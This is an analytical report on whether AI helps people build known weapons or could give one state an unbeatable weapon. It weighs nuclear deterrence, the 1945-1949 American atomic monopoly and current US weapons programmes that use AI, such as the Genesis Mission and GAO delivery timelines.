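# AI, Weapons Development and the Claim of an Unbeatable Weapon

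## What is claimed and how to test it

Weapons development turns an idea into something armed forces can use. Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute at many points, from the search for a design to the software that steers a finished missile. Officials, researchers and the heads of AI companies have made two major claims about the effects. The first is that AI will help people, including small groups that could not have managed alone, build weapons that already exist. The second is that AI will give one state a weapon its rivals cannot counter.

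Speakers often confuse the claim that AI helps people build known weapons with the claim that it could produce an unbeatable one. The first can be called "the uplift claim", because researchers use "uplift" for the improvement in a person's or group's performance with AI over what they achieve without it. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, since a model that helps a lone extremist carry out a deadly attack does not necessarily help a government defeat a great power.

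### Help with known weapons

In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice president of the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, testified to the US Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee on *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level or better ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. One problem on his list is the "malicious mentor", a system that explains to a nonexpert the specific steps towards a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. Mitre notes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it. But he adds that related technologies are making the building easier too, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, may do some of the work themselves.

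Much of the worry concerns disease. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column on the American news site, reported that almost all the AI leaders its writers question in private name the same top fear, a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The column calls that outcome plausible but not likely. *Extremists could use AI to make bioweapons capable of sparking future pandemics* (Galvin, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which technology and counter-terrorism experts worked through an imagined pandemic where an extremist group had used AI to create a new strain of enterovirus. The exercise aimed to find steps governments could take to reduce the danger, and NTI (2025), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the report on it.

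None of this evidence shows that AI has the claimed capability. The Axios answers measure what executives fear. The exercise assumed the extremists' success, which is sensible for rehearsing a response but doesn't measure capability. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recounts that despite the hyperbole, terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons of mass destruction in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is a reason for some caution. Most of that record predates capable AI, though, and the same article raises the question of whether gene editing and AI have changed the odds. To settle whether AI has the claimed capability, researchers would have to compare similar people attempting similar tasks with and without a model.

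If the uplift claim is entirely true, many more people could cause mass death. That is close to the opposite of one state dominating all the others, because know-how that reaches a small extremist group will presumably reach rival governments too. A person can therefore accept the uplift claim and reject the claim that one state will dominate, as the political scientist James Fearon does. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. According to the editors' summary, Fearon expects AGI to leave the nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now, and he thinks the main dangers are mass subversion and the spread of biological, chemical and radiological weapons to individuals and small groups.

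### The weapon no rival can answer

Mitre uses the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that emerges suddenly and gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. He asked the senators to imagine a leading lab announcing a model that could produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent of humans. These programmers might exploit vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks so well that they could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not retaliate in kind.

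The phrase "in kind" limits the claim. The strike in Mitre's example disables a retaliatory cyberstrike, but he does not claim that it would disable missiles aboard submarines. The effects he lists (an upset military balance in key theatres, proliferation, a faster race) fall well short of one state ruling the rest. In the spoken version of the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which suggests that nobody has found one yet.

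*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a much stronger version of the claim, drawn from its proponents' own writings, and calls it the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect the first builder of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets one actor impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. They think AI will take over AI research, so that a small lead compounds until nobody can close it. The leader would then apply that lead to military technology and become able to neutralise every opponent's defences cheaply and at little risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the bluntest of the writers quoted in the paper, forecasting an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dario Amodei, who runs the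 AI company Anthropic, has written more mildly of democracies turning an AI lead into a "durable advantage".

The word "superweapons" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage comparing the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology, because many local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Conquistadors. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state that achieved a "strategic monopoly" through AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms.

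Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish that monopoly from the lesser advantage of subnuclear dominance, which is superiority below the nuclear level that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. A cyberweapon that could black out a rival's cities or a drone force that could destroy any army in the field would confer subnuclear dominance. Either would be an enormous military advantage, but a strategic monopoly also requires that the rival lose any usable way of answering with nuclear weapons. Much writing about AI superweapons uses examples of subnuclear dominance to support conclusions that would follow only from a strategic monopoly.

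Some of the weapons that adherents of the dominance doctrine have in mind also appear in arguments about misuse, which adds to the confusion. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms, missile defences, automated industry and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy, along with bioweapons and cyberweapons, which AI companies already name in their safety policies as dangers of misuse. But a contagious pathogen could kill on a vast scale and still be useless for conquest, because the attacker would struggle to keep it out of its own cities.

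Looser comparisons with nuclear weapons do not help test the claim. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, likened frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) to nuclear weapons in a June 2026 speech, according to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 and had a product to promote, called his company's vulnerability-finding system and an Anthropic model "cyber nuclear weapons", according to The News International's *New AI weapon*.

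*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that calls racing to superintelligence self-defeating, states the claim more carefully. It sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, military capability must rise extremely rapidly or discontinuously, because a gradual rise would let other states build their own systems and keep rough parity. Second, the new capability must undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

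Nobody has said convincingly what such a capability would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes the pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage but notes that some important decision makers take it seriously. Its research agenda lists as open questions what form that advantage would take, what level of intelligence it would require, and whether it could be reached without violence, through extreme persuasion or economic power. Kreps and colleagues note that several contributors to their collection describe a competition to reach an "undefined AGI-enabled weapon capability". Claims about an undescribed weapon are hard to refute, but we can say what the weapon would have to do. Against a nuclear power, that depends on how deterrence works.

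### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack. A state can do this by denial, which makes an attack look likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens enough retaliation to leave the rival worse off even if its attack succeeds. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, since no country can count on stopping a large missile attack. The state must still be able to retaliate after the rival strikes first. If the rival could destroy the state's arsenal on the ground, it would be tempted to try, and in a crisis the state would be tempted to fire early.

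Second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is therefore important. States protect it by hiding some missiles in submarines and burying others in hardened silos. Some also use mobile launchers, trucks that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding. States also need to protect nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. A disarming first strike, meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used, has to overcome all of this in a very short time.

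An attacker trying to destroy all of a state's nuclear launchers has little room for error. Suppose the state has 100 launchers, and the attacker destroys each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is $p^{100}$. With $p = 0.95$, that chance is about 0.6 percent, and on average five launchers survive. With $p = 0.99$, it is about 37 percent. Even with $p = 0.999$, it is only about 90 percent, so a leader who ordered the attack would be accepting a roughly one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. Real launchers are not independent, since one compromised network might expose dozens and one good decoy might save dozens, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not estimate the chances of any real attack.

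Instead of destroying the launchers, an attacker could block the rival's launch orders by disabling its nuclear command and control, or shoot down whatever the rival fires. The dominance doctrine includes defences good enough to do the latter. According to the editors' summary in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon doubts that AGI will deliver either a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared adversary or a perfect defence.

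If a nuclear power keeps its second-strike capability, it can lose every conventional battle and still not be at the victor's mercy. Suppose one state's drones have destroyed its rival's army and the road to the capital is open. The rival's leaders, facing the end of their rule, can threaten to destroy the invader's cities, and the invader has to decide whether the capital is worth risking them. Fearon concludes that even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

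A claim that a weapon is unbeatable needs to specify the opponent and what is at stake. A threat to start a nuclear war over a blockade or a disputed island is much less believable than the same threat over national survival, so dominance in non-nuclear weapons could win a state a great deal even against a nuclear-armed opponent. Against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, it might win everything.

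Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that the stability of deterrence depends on what decision-makers expect from AI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that feared a disarming strike could attack first to prevent it, even if such a strike were technically impossible. The same fear motivates mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposed arrangement in which states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

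### From idea to fielded weapon

An idea becomes a fielded weapon through design, testing, production, deployment and training. Design produces a plan or a piece of code. Testing shows whether the design works in practice, and usually reveals faults that the designer has to fix. Production requires factories, materials and skilled workers. During deployment, the armed forces move the weapon to the units that will use it and keep it supplied and repaired. During training, crews learn to operate it and commanders learn what it is good for. The stages overlap, and a bad result at one stage can mean repeating an earlier one.

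Speeding up one stage of weapons development saves at most the time that stage takes. Suppose a missile takes ten years to go from idea to service, and design accounts for three of them. An AI that did all the design overnight would still leave seven years of work. Anyone assessing a claim that AI has "sped up weapons development" should therefore ask which stage it sped up. Mitre, drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, makes the related point that in military history the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than being the first to achieve the breakthrough.

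Software is the big exception. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so the production stage nearly disappears, which is one reason a cyberweapon is a natural candidate for a wonder weapon. Deployment is still necessary, and the attacker needs a way into networks that the defender controls and may change without notice. For physical weapons, adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to automate key industries and expand production capacity very rapidly. If that happened, the seven remaining years in the example would shrink too.

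A small group may need only one working device and a few people who can use it, while an army also needs a production line and trained reserves. The uplift claim can therefore be true at a level of AI assistance that would not help one state overpower another.

### Five tests for an unbeatable weapon

No treaty or military manual defines an unbeatable weapon, so this report applies a strict test, made up of the five questions below. A weapon that fails any of them may still win battles or deter attacks, but it does not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a capable nuclear rival.

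1. Coverage: does the weapon deal with all the rival's means of resistance at once? Mitre's cyberstrike stops the enemy's hackers and leaves other forces to be dealt with. Against a nuclear power the answer has to include submarines, mobile launchers, silos and aircraft, or else the command system behind them all.

2. Reliability: can its owner trust it without a full trial? Fearon counts the impossibility of real-world testing among the main obstacles to a disarming strike. A state can test the parts and simulate the rest, but the simulation contains only what the state knows about its enemy, and the first full trial is the war. AI may improve the simulation a great deal without telling its user what is missing from it.

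3. Speed of fielding: can the owner have enough of it in service before the rival reacts? This is the first condition in *The Manhattan Trap* applied to hardware. The clock starts when the rival notices, which may be well before the weapon is ready, and it stops when trained units have the weapon in quantity. A laboratory success stops nothing.

4. Resistance to countermeasures: does the weapon still work once the defender adapts? A countermeasure is anything a defender does to blunt a weapon, from software patches and jamming to decoys and netting. Fearon's list for a nuclear defender includes decoys, random movement, disconnecting systems from outside networks and alternative ways of delivering a warhead. The defender does not have to match the weapon, only to spoil it, and often has AI of its own to help. Adherents of the dominance doctrine would reply that a compounding lead in research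 lets the attacker overtake each countermeasure as it appears. That reply assumes that a lead in research becomes a lead in the field just as quickly.

5. Political use: can the owner turn the weapon into political results at a bearable cost? Destroying things is different from getting a government to obey. The owner needs a demand the loser can meet, some means of enforcing it, and a way to live with the damage, the reaction of other states and any harm at home. Amadori and colleagues describe one possible demand, that every rival shut down its AI programme. Enforcing it would mean inspecting or bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country for years.

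These questions apply differently to the uplift claim, because a terrorist group does not need to overcome all of a state's defences or survive its response. Some groups would consider the killing itself a success.

### The tests applied to an anti-tank missile

In a deliberately modest hypothetical case, an AI design tool gives one state an anti-tank missile that always hits its target, and nothing else changes.

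The missile's coverage is poor because it threatens tanks and other vehicles but not the rival's aircraft, ships, infantry or nuclear forces. Its reliability is excellent, because the army can fire a few hundred at old tanks on a range, in rain and smoke and at night, and count how many penetrate. The pace of fielding depends on factories and training schools, since the AI designed the missile but did not build the production line. Foreign intelligence services would probably hear about the missile while the first batches were still leaving the plant, and its first use in a war would reveal it to everyone else.

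The rival then puts out dummy tanks, which the missile hits as accurately as it would real ones. The rival also lays smoke, fits its vehicles with devices that shoot down incoming missiles, keeps its armour out of range and relies more on artillery and drones. Some of these countermeasures work badly at first, but each adaptation makes the missile less valuable, and its designers have to start again against a target that has changed.

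The missile might save a country from invasion or win a border war, but it could not make a nuclear-armed government surrender. Its main advantage is that a state can prove it works on a test range. A disarming strike lacks that advantage because no state can rehearse one against its rival's actual submarines.

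## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is the closest precedent for the claim that AI could give one state a weapon its rivals cannot counter. It is better evidence of what a state can do with a weapon only it has than the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, though writers on AI policy cite the project more often.

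The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so the United States did not face a second strike. This made its task easier than that of any state seeking a decisive strategic advantage today. But the United States had very few atomic bombs, which made the task harder.

### The stockpile and the means of delivering it

The figures below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT.

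| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 |

*Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for 1945 to 1949. Each is the midpoint of two successive official figures, rounded up where necessary (110 is halfway between 50 and 170). NRDC was probably converting mid-year counts into year-end ones, in which case the two tables are consistent.

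Secrecy hid the size of the American atomic stockpile from nearly everyone who needed to know it. *Early Atomic Air* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that President Truman was visibly shocked when the Atomic Energy Commission told him in April 1947 that the country had 13 bombs, none of them assembled. Military planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). Outsiders were still guessing in the 1980s, when *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, put the 1950 total at 700, more than double the figure the government later released.

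A stored bomb also needed a team to assemble it and an aircraft to carry it. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry it, and in early 1948 Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force responsible for atomic attack, had enough of them for a single group. It had six trained atomic crews that January. A team of 39 people took two days to assemble one weapon, and when tension over Berlin began to rise in March, the only such team was in the Pacific preparing for a test. Officials doubted they could ready 20 bombs in 30 days. SAC's commander, George Kenney, thought a successful attack needed at least 200, delivered all at once.

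Some of this was neglect. The aviator Charles Lindbergh, whom the Air Force asked to inspect SAC in 1948, reported that its average pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, more than two years after Hiroshima, and notes that tight budgets then held the force back. By January 1949 SAC had more than 120 modified bombers, which the Air Force still considered too few.

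### What the war plans expected

Military planners imagined an American atomic response to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe or the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) reports that the first joint plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the United States owned nine. Its drafters had no reliable information about the stockpile and assumed it was large. They also planned to launch bombers from Italy, India and China, where the United States had no usable bases.

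The next plan, Pincher, assumed that 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from satellite states would face 17 Western ones. Planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of the continent. Halfmoon, from 1948, was the first postwar plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved. It called for Western troops to retreat to the Rhine and eventually leave by sea, with the atomic offensive beginning about 15 days into the war. Trojan, an early 1949 revision more in line with the size of the arsenal, assigned 133 bombs to 70 urban and industrial targets.

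All of these plans described a long war like World War II, not a quick surrender. They included a blockade and, in Halfmoon, a land invasion to retake Europe.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of Trojan's opening attack. Its report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, generously assumed that every bomb would reach its target. It predicted that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, roughly one in ten people in the target cities. The report also predicted that the attack would not by itself cause the Soviet government to capitulate, and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The attack would not seriously impair the Red Army's initial advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages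 would cripple the advance later.

Harmon's committee still called the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war economy, and it recommended using it early. The Joint Chiefs regarded the findings on morale as informed opinion about a question nobody could settle. However, they accepted the general picture that the bomb would help win a long war but could not prevent the loss of Europe at the start of it.

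### What the monopoly obtained from Moscow

The United States won few concessions from the Soviet Union in these years that the bomb can plausibly explain. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have stopped the Soviet bomb project. Communist governments consolidated their hold on Eastern Europe, and in February 1948 the Czechoslovak communists took power in Prague.

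Berlin was the hardest test of the American monopoly. The victors of 1945 had divided the city among themselves, though it lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. When the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, Stalin cut the land and water routes to West Berlin, completing the blockade on 24 June 1948. He did this even though the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The American army could not have defended the city.

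Truman refused to leave Berlin or to force a way through the Soviet blockade. He approved an airlift, which the Joint Chiefs expected to fail in the long run, and sent B-29s to Britain. None of these planes could carry an atomic bomb, though newspapers assumed they were atomic bombers. Truman kept the atomic weapons in civilian hands, and until September 1948 his planners did not know whether he would authorise their use in a crisis.

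The airlift delivered about 2.5 million tons of coal, food and other supplies, and in May 1949 the Soviets reopened the routes. The bomb had not deterred the blockade or kept it from lasting eleven months. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes or march into the Western sectors, perhaps because they feared atomic attack. Moody notes, however, that American intelligence analysts often doubted that Stalin wanted a war. If the Soviets never intended to attack, the bomb cannot be credited with stopping them.

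The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than American planners had expected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bushwacker, a 1948 plan for a war in 1952, assumed that Moscow would still have no atomic bomb by then. After the test, officials could not agree on how much had changed. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force dissented from the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* and also disagreed with one another.

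### Two explanations for the failure

Political scientists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means making a rival do something or stop something it has begun. Compellence is generally harder, since the rival has to back down in public. Many scholars conclude from the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 that even sole possession of nuclear weapons is a poor tool for compellence. Gregg Herken's 1980 history, *The Winning Weapon*, portrays American leaders as overestimating both the bomb's diplomatic value and how long they would be alone in having it.

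Destroying cities is out of proportion to most disputes between states, so Stalin could guess that Truman would not kill millions of people over a currency reform. The Red Army also gave Stalin a way to retaliate, since it would probably have advanced to the English Channel after an atomic attack on Russia. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) extends the argument to AI in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

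Others reply that the United States never really tried to use its monopoly as a threat. The arsenal was tiny and slow to use, and Truman disliked the idea of using it. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) starts from the puzzle of why a country with sole possession of the bomb did so little to stop others from getting one. Some officers wanted to do more. Kenney wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that striking first would not be preventive war "because we are already at war". Truman never delivered an ultimatum on those lines, so the monopoly years can't show that such threats fail.

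How much the small size of the American arsenal explains Stalin's decision to blockade Berlin depends on what he believed about it. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project early in the war, so he may have known how few bombs the Americans had. If so, he was defying a weak force, and the blockade is little evidence of how he would have responded to a strong one. If he thought the Americans had hundreds of bombs ready, the size of the arsenal explains much less.

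The reply about restraint is harder to dismiss, but it means that anyone who expects an AI monopoly to confer world power must assume a government willing to carry out its threats. Truman's reluctance was partly personal, but it also came from the nature of the weapon, and his successor, Eisenhower, a general, shared that reluctance. In 1953 Eisenhower's advisers gave him preventive war against the Soviet Union as one of three options. He told them, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

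On balance, the monopoly is good evidence that being first to build a revolutionary weapon is not enough to make another great power obey. But it is weak evidence about how a rival with no such weapons would respond to a state that had thousands of them and was willing to use them.

### Superiority in the 1950s and early 1960s

The next decade removed the problem of numbers. The American stockpile passed 1,000 weapons in 1953 and 20,000 in 1961. Norris and colleagues count about 1,800 SAC bombers in mid-1960, with some 6,000 bombs allocated to them, against a Soviet long-range force of 100 Bear and 60 Bison aircraft. pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog analysis, claims that the United States had a brief window of nuclear primacy in the 1950s, meaning that it could have destroyed the Soviet arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage in return. (Whether AI could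 reopen such a window is a separate question.)

The Soviet Union did not behave like a state at America's mercy. It crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, when the United States had 3,692 nuclear weapons. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. They stayed and he let the deadline pass, but in 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall with his approval.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best evidence for the view that nuclear superiority lets a state compel its rivals. Khrushchev was behind in nuclear weapons, and he withdrew his missiles from Cuba under American pressure. But he was also badly outmatched in conventional forces in the Caribbean, and in return for the withdrawal the United States publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. Any of these might have been enough to persuade him, so it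 is unclear how much the nuclear imbalance mattered.

American air defences suggest that a small Soviet force that might get through worried Washington more than its own huge advantage reassured it. By the early 1960s, Norris and colleagues report, the continental air defences had 207,000 people and 2,612 interceptor aircraft, all to stop those 160 Soviet bombers. Eisenhower said that the only thing the country feared was an atomic attack from the air on its cities.

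So neither period provides the test that believers in an unbeatable weapon would want. The American arsenal was small during the monopoly, and by the time it was enormous, the Soviet Union could strike back.

### The monopoly on the five tests

During the American monopoly, the atomic bomb was not an unbeatable weapon because it could not counter every Soviet force. It threatened cities and factories, but Harmon's committee found that the Red Army would still be able to advance after an atomic attack.

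The evidence on reliability is mixed. Two bombs had worked in war, which is more proof than any AI superweapon is likely to have before its first use, but hitting targets in a defended country was harder. At the Bikini test of July 1946, in perfect weather and after months of practice, a B-29 crew missed its target, a battleship painted bright red, by nearly half a mile. Planners expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers over the Soviet Union. A separate study of whether Strategic Air Command could carry out its offensive reached Truman in January 1950. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, the Joint Chiefs passed the study to the Air Force to help correct deficiencies.

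The United States had a four-year head start in atomic weapons, and its laboratories stayed ahead of the Soviet Union's throughout, but it fielded their improvements too slowly for the lead to matter. In spring 1948 it tested an improved core that, according to Norris and colleagues, yielded 75 percent more energy from the same quantity of nuclear material. The first mass-produced bomb to use the improvement went into production in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet test.

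The bomb did better against direct countermeasures, because the Soviets had interceptors and anti-aircraft guns but could not be sure of stopping every aircraft. Instead, they ended the monopoly by building their own bomb, with help from their spies. Air & Space Forces Magazine observes that American secrecy mostly kept information from the airmen who were supposed to drop the bomb.

The monopoly failed most clearly in its political use. In November 1947 General Hoyt Vandenberg, soon to be the Air Force's chief of staff, complained that the armed services had no definitive statement of the country's long-range objectives. Planners did not know whether to destroy Soviet industry, the army, the Communist Party or some combination, or what kind of Russia was meant to follow.

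## AI in state weapons programmes

In the late 1940s, American laboratories stayed ahead of Soviet ones, but the US Air Force struggled to get the American bombs ready for use. AI could leave a state with the same gap between research and usable weapons if it speeds up research and little else. The United States is the best place to look for evidence because it already has weapons laboratories, factories and test ranges, has given some of its weapons scientists frontier models, and has auditors who publish figures on how long its weapons programmes take.

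### Frontier models at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the scientific work on American nuclear weapons. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the warheads. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. OpenAI says scientists at all three laboratories share the machine.

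A Los Alamos team has also used Venado to build a large model that predicts how materials break. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the preliminary results show "significant promise" in predicting the pattern of failure and the time until it happens. A good fracture model could replace some slow simulations, but these results concern accuracy and do not measure how much time the model has saved on any weapon.

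In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, make the best case for expecting large time savings. They cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model reportedly 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, because weather modelling resembles the complicated physics simulations behind modern conventional and nuclear weapons. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, better hardware alone would have needed about 23 years to deliver the same gain. They also cite the discovery of nearly 400,000 new stable compounds in materials science, a field that had been finding about 2,500 a year. Both results are civilian, and most of the compounds have only been predicted by computer and still have to be made and tested.

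Generous and colleagues expect the biggest change in problems where answers are easy to check. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians working for a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars, to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so the search would be worthwhile even if each idea had a tiny chance of success. This approach suits code-breaking, where a computer can check the answer, but not the development of a new warhead or an engine that has to run for thousands of hours.

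They argue that AI will force deep changes in American defence plans, so they have no obvious reason to play down its effects. Even so, as of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to build a single computing platform for American science. The platform is supposed to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI agents that explore designs and automate research, and tools for automated experiments and manufacturing. The secretary of energy had 270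 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one problem.

The Genesis Mission order names six priority fields, including biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, but not weapons. The Department of Energy later drew up a list of problems that does include them. The list had 26 entries when it was published in February, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). One entry in the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence". Another covers streamlining production and removing red tape at nuclear sites.

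According to Scientific American, the department's plans include an automated assistant that would schedule experiments, steer them as they run and carry out live diagnostics. AI would also help with safety planning at the hazardous sites where the department modernises and produces weapons, and improve the handoff to those sites from the weapons design groups. These plans address work that comes after the first design, so they could matter more than a faster design tool.

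So far these are plans. NNSA named "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as an aim when it asked outside organisations for ideas. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, reports that the department wants to double the productivity of research. The order requires a yearly progress report to the president, the first by 24 November 2026. The report must cover measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes, among other things, but not how much sooner anything entered service.

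Even if new US warheads clearly arrived sooner, it would be hard to attribute this to AI, because extra money and a reorganisation may explain it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports a request for $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons activities, up from $24.2 billion in fiscal 2026. NNSA is also merging parts of two older programmes into one for "rapid and advanced capabilities", which will design and prototype new systems.

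### Aires Tide

The Genesis Mission's most concrete product in weapons work is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced on 24 June as the first tangible demonstration of the platform. Engineers used AI, high-performance computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) to take it from design to flight test. NNSA describes the timeline as "sharply compressed" and the cost as lower. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026) attributes the claim to the agency.

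To quantify "sharply compressed", we would need the start and flight dates of Aires Tide and of a similar vehicle built by conventional methods. We would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, because printing a part can be faster than machining it whether or not AI designed it. Aires Tide is a proof of concept, so its flight is not evidence that AI speeds up production, deployment or training.

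There is less evidence for China. Generous and colleagues say that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the People's Liberation Army, while American national security agencies lack the computing infrastructure and purchasing rules to make wide use of the most powerful models. If they are right, Chinese weapons designers may have better access to AI, but this doesn't show that AI has brought any Chinese missile or aircraft into service sooner.

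### Twelve years to a first capability

The most useful public figures on delivery times come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The July edition covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, worth more than $2.4 trillion. The major ones take an average of just over 12 years from programme start to initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the weapon in a minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had reached that point took an average of 132 months, while another 17 have yet to reach it and are expected to take an average of 149 months.

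These figures are useful for showing how programmes spend their time, but they understate the time from idea to fielded weapon. They leave out research done before the programme began and end before the armed forces have the weapon in quantity. Nearly all of these programmes also began before frontier models existed, so their slowness is not evidence that AI doesn't help.

Design takes up some of the time in weapons programmes. The US Navy's planned ocean surveillance ship has twin hulls, so small changes in weight alter how it sits in the water. By January 2026 the builder had finished only about 20 percent of the functional design, and the Navy now expects the first ship in July 2031, four years later than planned. Software good at balancing weight and layout might have saved much of that time. The Navy also cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years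 of trouble with an unstable design.

Other delays have little to do with how fast engineers work. The Navy moved the purchase of its next attack submarine from 2035 to 2040 because of budget limits. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that a growing list of issues went unaddressed because the developers were not incorporating user feedback, a problem that faster coding by AI would not have fixed.

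The Pentagon has a quicker route, which it intends programmes to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took it began with technologies that were not ready, and many struggled to mature them in time. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. A wonder weapon would presumably depend on new technology, which has slowed these programmes down, and this is a reason to doubt that AI would produce one quickly.

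### The Columbia-class submarine

Columbia-class submarines will carry American second-strike missiles at sea for most of this century. The first boat, whose construction formally began in 2020, is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. GAO reports an estimated delivery date of March 2029, with initial operational capability planned for October 2030.

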